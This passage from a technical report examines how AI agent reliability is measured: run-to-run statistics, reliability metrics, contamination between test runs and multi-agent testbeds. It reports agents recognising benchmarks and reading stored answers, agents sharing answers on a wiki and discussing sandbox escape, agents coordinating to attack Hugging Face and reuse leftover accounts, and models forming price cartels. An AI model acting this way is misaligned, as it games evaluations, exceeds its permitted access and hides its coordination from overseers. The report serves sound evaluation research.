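where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and q/N is the remaining noise from chance within each task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average was 48 percent with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too optimistic. A company that tests its agent hundreds of times on 20 restaurants still knows only about 20 restaurants.

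### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues built the most complete baseline so far. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across repeated runs; robustness to altered conditions; predictability, meaning how well the agent assesses itself; and safety, meaning how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They divide these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The main ones follow, with invented figures for the booking agent.

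| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed | 4 successes in 5 runs give 0.36 |
| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 | 72 percent instead of 80 gives 0.90 |
| Calibration | 1 − Σ (nₖ/N) × the gap between average confidence and success rate in group k, where group k holds nₖ of N tasks with similar confidence | 90 percent confidence and 50 percent success give 0.60 |
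| Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | The same agent gets 0.59 |
| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Violations on 4 percent of tasks with severity 0.5 give 0.98 |

Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. Agent A from the earlier example would get 0.36 and agent B 0.52. With only five runs per task, an erratic agent also tends to score too high. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should get 0, but its score from five runs would average 0.20, because so few runs often come out lopsided by chance. Three other consistency measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes across runs, the order of those actions, and the time and money it spends.

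Robustness has separate ratios for tool faults, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for rephrased instructions. Predictability has a third measure, discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It matters because an agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every request and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its users can't tell which requests will fail. Its Brier score, on a scale where 1 is best, is 0.79. If it reported 95 percent on the requests it fulfilled and 30 percent on the rest, the score would be 0.97.

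The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world. For the booking agent, these might include whether a user can undo a wrong booking and whether the company can stop the agent in time.

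### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24. The team ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They then had GPT-4o write five casual rewordings of each task, with typos. They also changed the names and formats of data fields and gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of a fault such as a timeout. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

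They found that accuracy rose substantially over those two years but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already solved. From run to run, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration noticeably improved in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench and not on GAIA, so an agent's confidence might roughly match how often it succeeds without indicating which attempts will fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

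Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. In late November 2026 its newest models were still those in the paper (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7), so the tracker can't be used to tell whether later models follow the same pattern. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one of the higher scores, presumably because it fails so often.

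The two scales in the headline comparison aren't equivalent. Most agents already have nearly perfect scores for tool faults and format changes, which leaves little room for improvement in two ninths of the overall score. The six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability. The individual measures are therefore better evidence than the combined score, and they show that outcome consistency and discrimination are still well short of 1.

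The agents may also have scored well on tool faults partly because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. If the experiments worked that way, the agent had to handle a fault in only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Eleven of the 15 agents score at least 0.97 for faults, but none does for rephrased instructions, where every change reached the agent.

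A fixed environment also must not reveal the answers or show agents that they are being tested. Princeton researchers found that agents on GAIA could read the correct answers in a stored file, recognize the benchmark from a file path, or look up the answers on public websites, and they fixed all three problems for the final version. They also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so the consistency figures of 30 to 75 percent in early accounts of the work are out of date.

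### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do and that they tried only one harness on each. Running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. A language model judged the safety violations, so its errors affect the safety scores. GAIA's agents also browse the live web, which weakens it as a baseline because some of the variation between runs may come from pages that changed.

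A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected to the equal weights because a bank would care far more about severe harm than about uneven computing costs. The reviewer also asked whether some measures overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids both problems by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum result for each before the runs begin. Setting the minimums first also prevents a company from choosing ones that its agent has already met.

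Rabanser and colleagues point out that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. They accept that these differences would disappear at perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition and can safely report full confidence every time, but current agents are far from that. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes a related argument from CORE-Bench, where accuracy has nearly reached its ceiling. It argues that measures such as outcome consistency and calibration can still distinguish agents when accuracy no longer does.

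The harder version of the objection is that accuracy could become high enough without being perfect. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9 to 99.999 percent and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They note that reliability would reach 100 percent in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they reject that forecast because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. This is a plausible judgment, but their data don't test it. A much lower threshold would probably be enough for a restaurant booking, where a failure spoils someone's evening.

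Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and Rabanser and colleagues would leave out the consistency measure for such a tool. Users of the booking agent want a consistent outcome, but they have little reason to care whether it searches restaurants in the same order each time.

### Cosmetic changes to a desktop

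In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They used 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a slide or changing a system setting. As a baseline, each agent tried every task three times on an unchanged desktop. For comparison, they combined the first of those runs with one run on each of two desktops altered in ways that didn't affect what the agent had to do. Both altered desktops had a different cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone, and one also had a different wallpaper.

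| Model | pass^1, unchanged | pass^1, altered | pass^3, unchanged | pass^3, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.612 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.561 | 0.454 | 0.416 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.516 | 0.357 | 0.355 |

Claude's average success rate fell by 2.7 points, but the share of tasks it solved all three times fell by 5.5. The figures for the altered desktop include one run on the normal desktop, so the two altered runs must have scored about 4 points lower on average than the runs they replaced. Only Claude's decline was statistically significant. GPT-5's decline could be due to chance, and Kimi was already so inconsistent that the changes made hardly any difference.

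Under Rabanser and colleagues' robustness formula, Claude would score 0.675/0.702, or 0.96, which looks close to perfect. The same ratio for pass^3 is 0.91. A robustness score that compares only average success can therefore miss part of the loss in repeatability, so testers should report both ratios.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for causes of inconsistency. Removing randomness from the models' word choices helped two smaller models and hurt a third. Clearer instructions helped more. When the team rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading program checked, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.576 and Claude's from 0.612 to 0.673. One original task asked for a "note" on a slide, which could mean a comment or speaker notes, but the grader accepted only speaker notes. Some apparent unreliability can therefore come from unclear success criteria. Similarly, a user who asks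 the booking agent for a table "around seven" may count 7:45 as a success one week and a failure the next.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Five runs per task can expose an agent that often fails, but they say little about rare failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the solution of

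(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

For five runs without a failure, the exact formula gives 45 percent, so an agent that solved a task five times out of five may still fail it almost half the time. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the estimated standard error is zero when every run has the same outcome, even though the true success rate may be well below 1. Supporting the blog post's threshold of 99.9 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and supporting 99.999 percent would take about 300,000.

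The choice of requests determines what the limit applies to. If the company draws 300 requests at random from its users' actual mix, a clean record puts an upper limit on the overall failure rate for that mix. If it runs three requests a hundred times each, it learns only about those three. The rule also requires the runs to be independent, and runs that share an account or a memory may not be. For example, ten thousand clean runs on one account could all depend on the platform continuing to treat that account favorably.

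### What these tests hold fixed

All of these tests change the environment on a schedule the testers chose in advance. The agent's behavior doesn't affect the wallpaper or the 20 percent chance of a fault in each tool call. In the notation of Trivedi and colleagues, the changes replace one P with another but never make it depend on the agent's policy π. The results therefore describe baseline reliability under a range of conditions but can't show closed-loop reliability.

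Which agent looks better can depend on whether errors are random or caused by the agent's own actions. One in five of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues inject is a rate-limit error, which a server returns when a client has sent too many requests. In their test, this error occurs at random, even if the agent has sent very few requests. An agent that immediately retries after every error would lose nothing by it, and might well outscore one that waits. On a booking site that counts requests, each retry would bring the next error closer, and the same agent could have its account suspended.

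## Keeping test runs from influencing one another

Calculations such as the rule of three treat each run as separate evidence, assuming that every run starts from the same state and that the agent has no information from the other runs. This is easy to arrange for a chatbot that answers exam questions without tools, but an agent with web access, shared storage or a memory can change the state in which the next run starts. The booking agent might leave an unfinished reservation on the site, a note in a shared folder, or a remark in its memory that a certain restaurant never replies.

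If traces left by earlier runs make later runs easier or harder, the average success rate will be wrong, and adding runs won't correct it. Traces can also cause runs in the same group to tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the average less precise than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

### Searches that turned into web pages

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that agents working on it had accidentally left traces for one another. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that some commercial websites automatically turn each search into a lasting page that search engines can find. The agents' searches on those sites became pages that later agents could read. One of them correctly concluded that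 several others had already looked for the same puzzle.

Such a page can reveal how an earlier agent broke up the question or what it guessed, even if it doesn't contain the answer. The post compares this to ants' scent trails, an example of what biologists call stigmergy, or coordination through traces in a shared environment. Agents with the same question tend to search for the same things, so the traces probably collect where later agents will look, and each round of testing can add more. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the traces help. One reader asked what an agent could gain from learning that others had searched before it. The post's author suspects that the agent becomes more convinced it is in a test, which could change its behavior even if the page doesn't help it answer the question.

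Anthropic also checked its BrowseComp results for unintended solutions, in which the agent got the right answer in a way the test wasn't meant to allow. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives corrected scores for a single agent and for a multi-agent setup, in which a coordinating agent delegates the research to others. Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

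| Model and setup | Unintended solutions found | Score before | Score after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 (0.24 percent) | 83.97 | 83.73 | Marked all 3 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 (0.87 percent) | 86.81 | 86.57 | Reran all 11 without the leaks; 8 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 (0.71 percent) | 74.72 | 74.01 | Marked all 9 wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 (0.87 percent) | 82.62 | 82.07 | Reran all 11 without the leaks; 5 still correct |

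Opus's rate of unintended solutions is more than three times as high with several agents as with one, but Sonnet's two rates are close. The single-agent counts also include only the cases that an earlier check had missed. These results are therefore weak evidence that multi-agent setups are more prone to unintended solutions. The score also depends on the correction method. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the unintended multi-agent Opus solutions wrong, the score would have fallen to 85.94 instead of 86.57.

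These counts cover unintended solutions in general, including answers that had leaked onto the web, so they don't measure how often one run influenced another. The corrections to the Opus scores are also small compared with chance variation. Each is about a quarter of the standard error, which is about 1 point for a success rate of about 86 percent on 1,266 questions.

A leaked answer and a trace from an earlier run distort a test in different ways. An answer that is online before testing starts is available to every run, so it inflates the score without making the runs depend on one another. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) found that, across three benchmarks, agents came across datasets with the correct answers for about 3 percent of questions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions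 fell by about 15 percent. A trace is available only to the runs that come after it, so run 400 may succeed for a reason that didn't exist for run 1.

Similar behavior in many runs isn't enough to show that they influenced one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that in 18 runs the model tried to identify the benchmark its question came from. According to Anthropic, the idea arose independently in those runs, which is unsurprising for copies of one model in the same situation. Better evidence of influence would be a page or file that one run wrote and another read.

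### Agents that left messages for one another

The contact between runs on BrowseComp was accidental, but agents communicated deliberately in three other cases from 2026. The largest began on July 8, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The company meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared an internal software repository. According to a report from the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them came to use a common message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

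Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, so their results were no longer the independent attempts that pass^k requires. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so one agent's failure may have helped another succeed. In a random sample of 30 runs, Wijk and colleagues found 9 in which the agent had received assignments from a single agent, either directly or through others. Agents launched on July 10 and 11 joined the board that the first agents had set up, so launching a new group didn't make its runs independent of the earlier ones.

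If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 were no more than 6 percent of the agents. But the remaining runs wouldn't be a fair sample if testers discarded those, because the agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so noticed the others, were usually ones whose tasks had turned out to be impossible. The figures are also approximate, since the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents and some of the communication was missing from their data.

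In a case that came to light in September, agents in earlier runs passed answers to agents in later ones. Independent researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a little-used German wiki, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. Agents that met a question early sometimes posted answers, and later agents used them when they got the same question. From mid-June, agents also exchanged information about the timing of later rounds. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this let agents cheat by using the work of others. Because a later agent could find the answer on the wiki,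 its success doesn't necessarily show that it could do the research.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. But the researchers could see only the public posts, and Xinhua notes that they couldn't tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. If the tasks were part of training, the shared answers may have distorted what the agents learned rather than a measured success rate.

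The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the same problem on a smaller scale. In July it was comparing two simulated computer networks by running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and telling them how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them. AISI identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The number of runs that depended on others may differ, because an agent can benefit from a leftover file without doing anything unsanctioned itself.

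### The effective number of runs

Testers can calculate how much evidence they lose when runs in the same batch tend to succeed or fail together. Let r be the correlation between the results of any two runs in a batch. It is 0 if one result carries no information about the other and 1 if the two are always the same. If a single result has variance σ², the average of m runs in a batch has variance

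σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

For independent runs this is the familiar σ²/m. The extra factor arises because each run is also correlated with the m − 1 others. If a test consists of n runs in independent batches of m, its average is therefore as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. This is the effective number of runs. For 500 runs in batches of 50 with r = 0.1, it is 500/5.9, or about 85. At a success rate of 95 percent, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.4 points, which is more than the booking agent's whole drop from 95 percent in September to 93 in October.

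The following table gives the effective number for 500 runs.

| Runs per batch | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 459 | 263 | 91 |
| 50 | 336 | 85 | 20 |
| 500 | 83 | 10 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between runs, too weak to notice in any pair, removes most of the evidence if all 500 runs share one environment. Adding runs to the same batch soon stops helping, because a batch can't provide more evidence than 1/r independent runs, where r is the correlation between runs. With r = 0.1, that limit is 10, even if testers run the agent 5,000 times. At the same correlation, dividing the 500 runs into 50 batches of 10, with a full reset between batches, would raise the effective number of independent runs from 10 to 263.

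A record with no failures is also weaker evidence. In batches of 50 with r = 0.1, 300 runs without a failure count as about 51 independent runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 6 percent instead of 1 percent.

Testers can estimate r from how much success rates vary between batches. With 50 runs per batch and a success rate of 95 percent, chance alone would give those rates a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If the observed standard deviation is 7.5 points, r is about 0.1. The estimate requires more than one batch and is still rough with ten. The batches also have to be independent of one another, unlike OpenAI's successive launches in July.

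The formula applies whatever causes the correlation. A server outage that spoils half a batch reduces the evidence just as shared notes do, although among copies in everyday use many users' requests would also fail at once. But the formula covers only precision, and a precise answer can still be misleading. Suppose testers run batches of 50 copies of the booking agent at once on a site with 40 free tables, and in every batch exactly 40 copies get a table. One copy's success makes another's slightly less likely, so r is negative (−1/49), the denominator is zero, and the effective number is infinite. The testers would know precisely what share of the copies got a table, 80 percent, but they wouldn't know how well one copy does on its own.

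### What the remedies cost in realism

A reset puts the free tables, the account and the agent's memory back to a saved state before each run. It works best when testers own the whole environment. The WebArena benchmark, for example, uses self-hosted shopping, content-management and collaboration sites so that testers can restore them. Testers don't have that control over the public web. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left there, and on the German wiki some agents made backup pages after a moderator began deleting the originals. A complete reset also erases the account's history, and a real customer's history can affect how restaurants treat their agent.

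Frozen copies of websites prevent agents from leaving public traces and give every run the same pages. They suit a benchmark such as BrowseComp fairly well, because agents only need to read, but testers must copy enough pages, and an agent may still search for something they didn't think to save. They are much less suitable for testing the booking agent, because a saved copy of a restaurant's site can't respond to it. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* suggests a compromise, which is to route agents' searches through a temporary environment that writes nothing to the public web. That would keep some of the realism of live searching, but it can't include a real booking, because booking a table changes the site.

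Giving each run its own account prevents one run's cancellations from affecting how the platform treats the next. But a new account has no history, so the platform may trust it less than an established customer's, and a tester who opens 500 accounts may look like an attacker. Separate accounts also don't make the tables that earlier runs booked available again. In the AISI case, agents used accounts that another agent had left behind, so testers have to make sure that each run can access only its own account.

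Searching for traces doesn't change the agent's environment, but it finds only what the searchers can recognize. The LessWrong post proposes checking a benchmark's questions against sites that create pages from searches, before testing and after each round. The check would have to avoid those sites' own search boxes, because searching there would create more such pages. After the report on the German wiki came out, a German researcher gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the other agents had used. Within hours he was sharing more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, though most finds are small and much of the activity is unconfirmed.

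Testers can also look for traces in the records of the runs. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites, had a second model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if staff confirmed that it came from a page about the test. An improved check later found three cases this process had missed. Blocking websites makes the test slightly less realistic, because an ordinary user's agent could open them.

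Randomizing the order of runs makes comparisons fairer without making the test less realistic, but it doesn't stop runs from influencing one another. Suppose a company runs version 3.1 of its agent 200 times and then version 3.2 200 times, and that traces left by earlier runs raise the success rate by 1 point for every 100 runs completed. Version 3.2 will look about 2 points better even if the versions are equally good. If the company shuffles the 400 runs, both versions gain about 2 points and the comparison is fair, although both success rates are too high. Shuffling fails if one version leaves better notes than the other, because both versions can read them. In that case, each version needs its own environment.

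Testers can also use the order of the runs to check whether the other remedies have worked. If the success rate rises or falls steadily over the sequence, something is probably carrying over between runs, or the outside world is changing. Testers can tell which by running a few extra batches from a fresh copy of the starting state at the same time as the later runs, because a change in the outside world should affect the fresh batches too. They can't do this on a live platform, where the starting state can't be copied.

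How much isolation is worthwhile depends on the claim the test is meant to support. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, but it now requires a justification each time. To measure the booking agent's baseline reliability, the company can isolate every run, because that figure should exclude the effects of earlier runs. Once the agent is on the market, however, it will routinely encounter pages and messages left by other agents, so a test that removes them all may give a success rate that no user will get.

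## Testing the agent against other agents that respond to it

Before a launch, a company can estimate closed-loop reliability by running its agent in a test environment with counterparts that react to it. For the booking agent, these would be rival agents, restaurants and users. The company has to decide how to simulate each counterpart and how much each may change in response to the agent. A bad choice can mislead people more than a static test would, because they will assume that the reliability estimate already accounts for adaptation.

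### Choosing the counterparts

| Counterpart | What the test holds fixed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Every rule it follows | Failures in situations the testers thought of | Tactics that nobody wrote into the script |
| Frozen learned policy | A policy that came out of training and no longer changes | Weaknesses against skilled opponents | Rivals that learn the agent's habits |
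| Language-model agent | The model, its instructions and its tools | Deals, deception and misunderstandings within a run | Learning from one run to the next, unless it has a memory |
| Agent that updates between rounds | The update rule and the starting policy | Gains that vanish once rivals have adapted | Responses that the update rule doesn't allow |
| People | Who takes part, for what pay, over how many sessions | Responses that no simulation includes | Changes slower than the trial |

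Scripted agents are good for studying one variable at a time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts report overlapping parts of the truth. One of them lies at a fixed rate, and nobody tells the agent that a source may be unreliable. Anthropic varied this rate and compared the agent with two simple policies, one that trusts every report and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

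However, the lying scout doesn't react to the agent. A real deceiver might tell the truth for weeks and lie only when a lot is at stake, or stop lying when the agent begins to check. So the 85 percent is a baseline figure, even though the test involves several parties.

Learned policies make tougher opponents than most scripts because training has removed their obvious mistakes. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used them to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. He divided the field into 160 cells, varied the starting situation, and kept the situations in which TiZero fell furthest short of a reference policy. One weakness he found involved the offside rule. In other games, he scored every combination of opponent and environment and found that the hardest pair did not consist of the opponent and environment that were hardest on average.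 A company testing a booking agent may therefore miss the combination in which the agent does worst if it picks the toughest rival and the toughest restaurant separately.

Language-model agents can come up with tactics during the test. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a simulation in which three models sold drinks that each had bought for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. A scripted agent would make that move only if a tester had thought of it. But agents that all run on one model may behave unusually alike, since Anthropic found that copies of a model often make identical choices.

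People are the most realistic counterparts, but a single session shows only their first reaction. Trivedi and colleagues want the same participants to return several times, at intervals, so that they can change their habits. They also note that most red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, still happens in one attempt or one batch, so the testers don't learn from the system's defenses.

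A company that already has an agent on the market can also reuse its logs to estimate how a new version would perform. If the old version telephoned restaurants in 10 percent of cases and the new one would do so in 40 percent of similar cases, each logged call counts four times in the estimate. This takes almost no extra work, but the restaurants in the log were reacting to an agent that seldom called. They might stop answering one that called four times as often. Trivedi and colleagues describe extending this method to strategic counterparts as an open problem.

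### Requirements for a valid test

Trivedi and colleagues require counterparts to adapt strategically, so testers have to state an update rule by which tactics that pay spread among them. A common one from online learning is

xᵢ′ = xᵢe^(ηuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼe^(ηuⱼ),

where xᵢ is the share of rivals that use tactic i this week, xᵢ′ is the share next week, uᵢ is the tactic's success rate, and η sets how fast rivals adapt. Suppose half of the rivals book in the morning and succeed 60 percent of the time, and the other half book at noon and succeed 40 percent of the time. With η = 2, about 60 percent will book in the morning next week. With η = 0 nobody ever adapts, and with a very large η almost everyone switches at once.

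The test counterparts should also be calibrated against deployment, so that they adapt the way real ones do. If live records show that a 20-point advantage moved rivals from an even split to 60–40 in one week, η should be about 2. If the same shift took three months, a test with η = 2 would exaggerate how quickly the booking agent loses its advantage. The records may also show that rivals don't follow this rule at all. A new agent has no live records, so its developers have to borrow the estimate from a similar product or try a range of values.

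Testers must also limit how deeply the parties predict one another. Suppose that tables become available at nine, and the simplest rival requests one five seconds later. A second rival predicts this and makes its request after four seconds, and a third predicts the second and makes its request after three. A booking agent that waits three and a half seconds beats the first two rivals but loses to the third, so one more level of prediction lowers its success rate from 100 percent to zero. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, so testers should report results for several.

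The result also depends on which equilibrium the test measures. Trivedi and colleagues use a definition of equilibrium in which no party can do better, from any situation, by changing only its own policy. More than one equilibrium may exist. If two agents both prefer a table at seven but would accept one at eight, either might end up with the earlier table, and neither could gain by changing its policy alone. A user who wants seven o'clock would always get it in one equilibrium and never in the other. An average of 50 percent would describe neither, so testers should report how often each equilibrium arises.

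To compare two versions of an agent, testers should start the counterparts with the same policies and memories each time and let them adapt to each version separately. If version 3.2 meets rivals that have already spent a month adapting to version 3.1, the comparison is unfair. Testers should also repeat each test, because chance can push the same counterparts toward different patterns. Trivedi and colleagues consider a score from only one such history to be a demonstration rather than a measurement.

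### Testbeds with several agents

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, from 2021, was an early attempt to make such comparisons systematic. Its agents learn by trial and error in simple multiplayer games. The agents under test, called the focal population, are placed with a background population of unfamiliar agents that the testers trained in advance. The score is the average reward of the focal agents only. They are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, so an agent that does well only alongside other focal agents will score badly when they are the minority. A later version has more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues list Melting Pot among testbeds whose simulated actors evolve together, but this describes its training better than its tests, where the background agents no longer learn.

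Concordia applies a similar idea to agents that communicate in ordinary language. A language model acts as game master, like the host of a tabletop role-playing game, and describes what happens when the agents act. In a 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, entrants submitted agents for situations that included negotiation and collective action. The organizers found large gaps in the agents' ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, particularly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Because the game master decides whether an action works, its judgment is a source of error.

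Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, from late 2025, is closer to the booking agent's situation. Customers' agents look for restaurants and other services, and businesses' agents make them offers. One set of experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the models tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer. Businesses that discovered this would have good reason to focus on speed and neglect quality. The experiments don't show how a market would change after businesses had acted on that incentive for months.

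### Vending machines side by side

In Vending-Bench Arena, from the company Andon Labs, several agents serving different owners' interests run vending machines at the same location and compete over a simulated year. The Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench*, a test for one agent, in which Petersson (2025) found that every model had some runs that went off course, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. An agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year.

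Few other tests of this kind inform decisions about new models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson reports finding only one other example in system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models. It was a set of basic multi-agent tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both kinds of result for the same three models.

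| Model | Alone, average of six runs | Arena, average of four games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12 percent |

The solo test correctly predicted the winner, GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games. But Grok, which led Opus by $1,302 in the solo test, trailed it by $164 in the games, a difference much too small to interpret. On the solo leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the error ranges for the top five models run from about $1,070 to $2,090. If scores vary between games with a standard deviation of $1,500, then by the formula for comparing two averages, it would take about 35 games per model to detect a difference of $1,000 and more than 1,300 to detect one of $164. A simulated year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so 35 of them would cost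 nearly $17,000, not including the fees for its rivals.

The lower incomes don't measure adaptation either, because three machines in one place share customers even if their operators ignore each other. Testers could separate the two effects by adding a third setup, in which the agent competes with machines that keep fixed prices and stock. The drop in income from the solo setup to this one would come from sharing customers. Any further change when rivals can respond would come from their adaptation, and income could rise if they chose to keep prices high.

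In an earlier round, two models may have finished in the opposite order from their solo ranking. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. On the solo leaderboard, Opus 4.7 was still third in September 2026, and GPT-5.5 wasn't in the top five. The Blockchain News article is a weak source because it relies on a post by the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

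The counterparts in the Arena also change whenever a company releases a new model. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced such conduct to training in running businesses and in resisting hostile agents, and left that training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found fewer cartels than before, although Anderson reports that the conduct disappeared, and the model also earned less. An agent tested in July against rivals that ran on Opus 5 would have met a market full of cartels, but those cartels might have ended when the rivals were next updated. A closed-loop reliability claim should therefore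 include the counterparts' versions as well as the agent's own.

### Rankings that depend on the rivals

Even with unlimited games, there may be no single best agent. Imagine that the booking platform allows each agent six requests a day, and that a popular restaurant releases one table in the morning, one at noon and one in the evening. When two agents compete, the one that sends more requests for a table gets it. Three agents divide their requests differently:

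| Agent | Morning | Noon | Evening |
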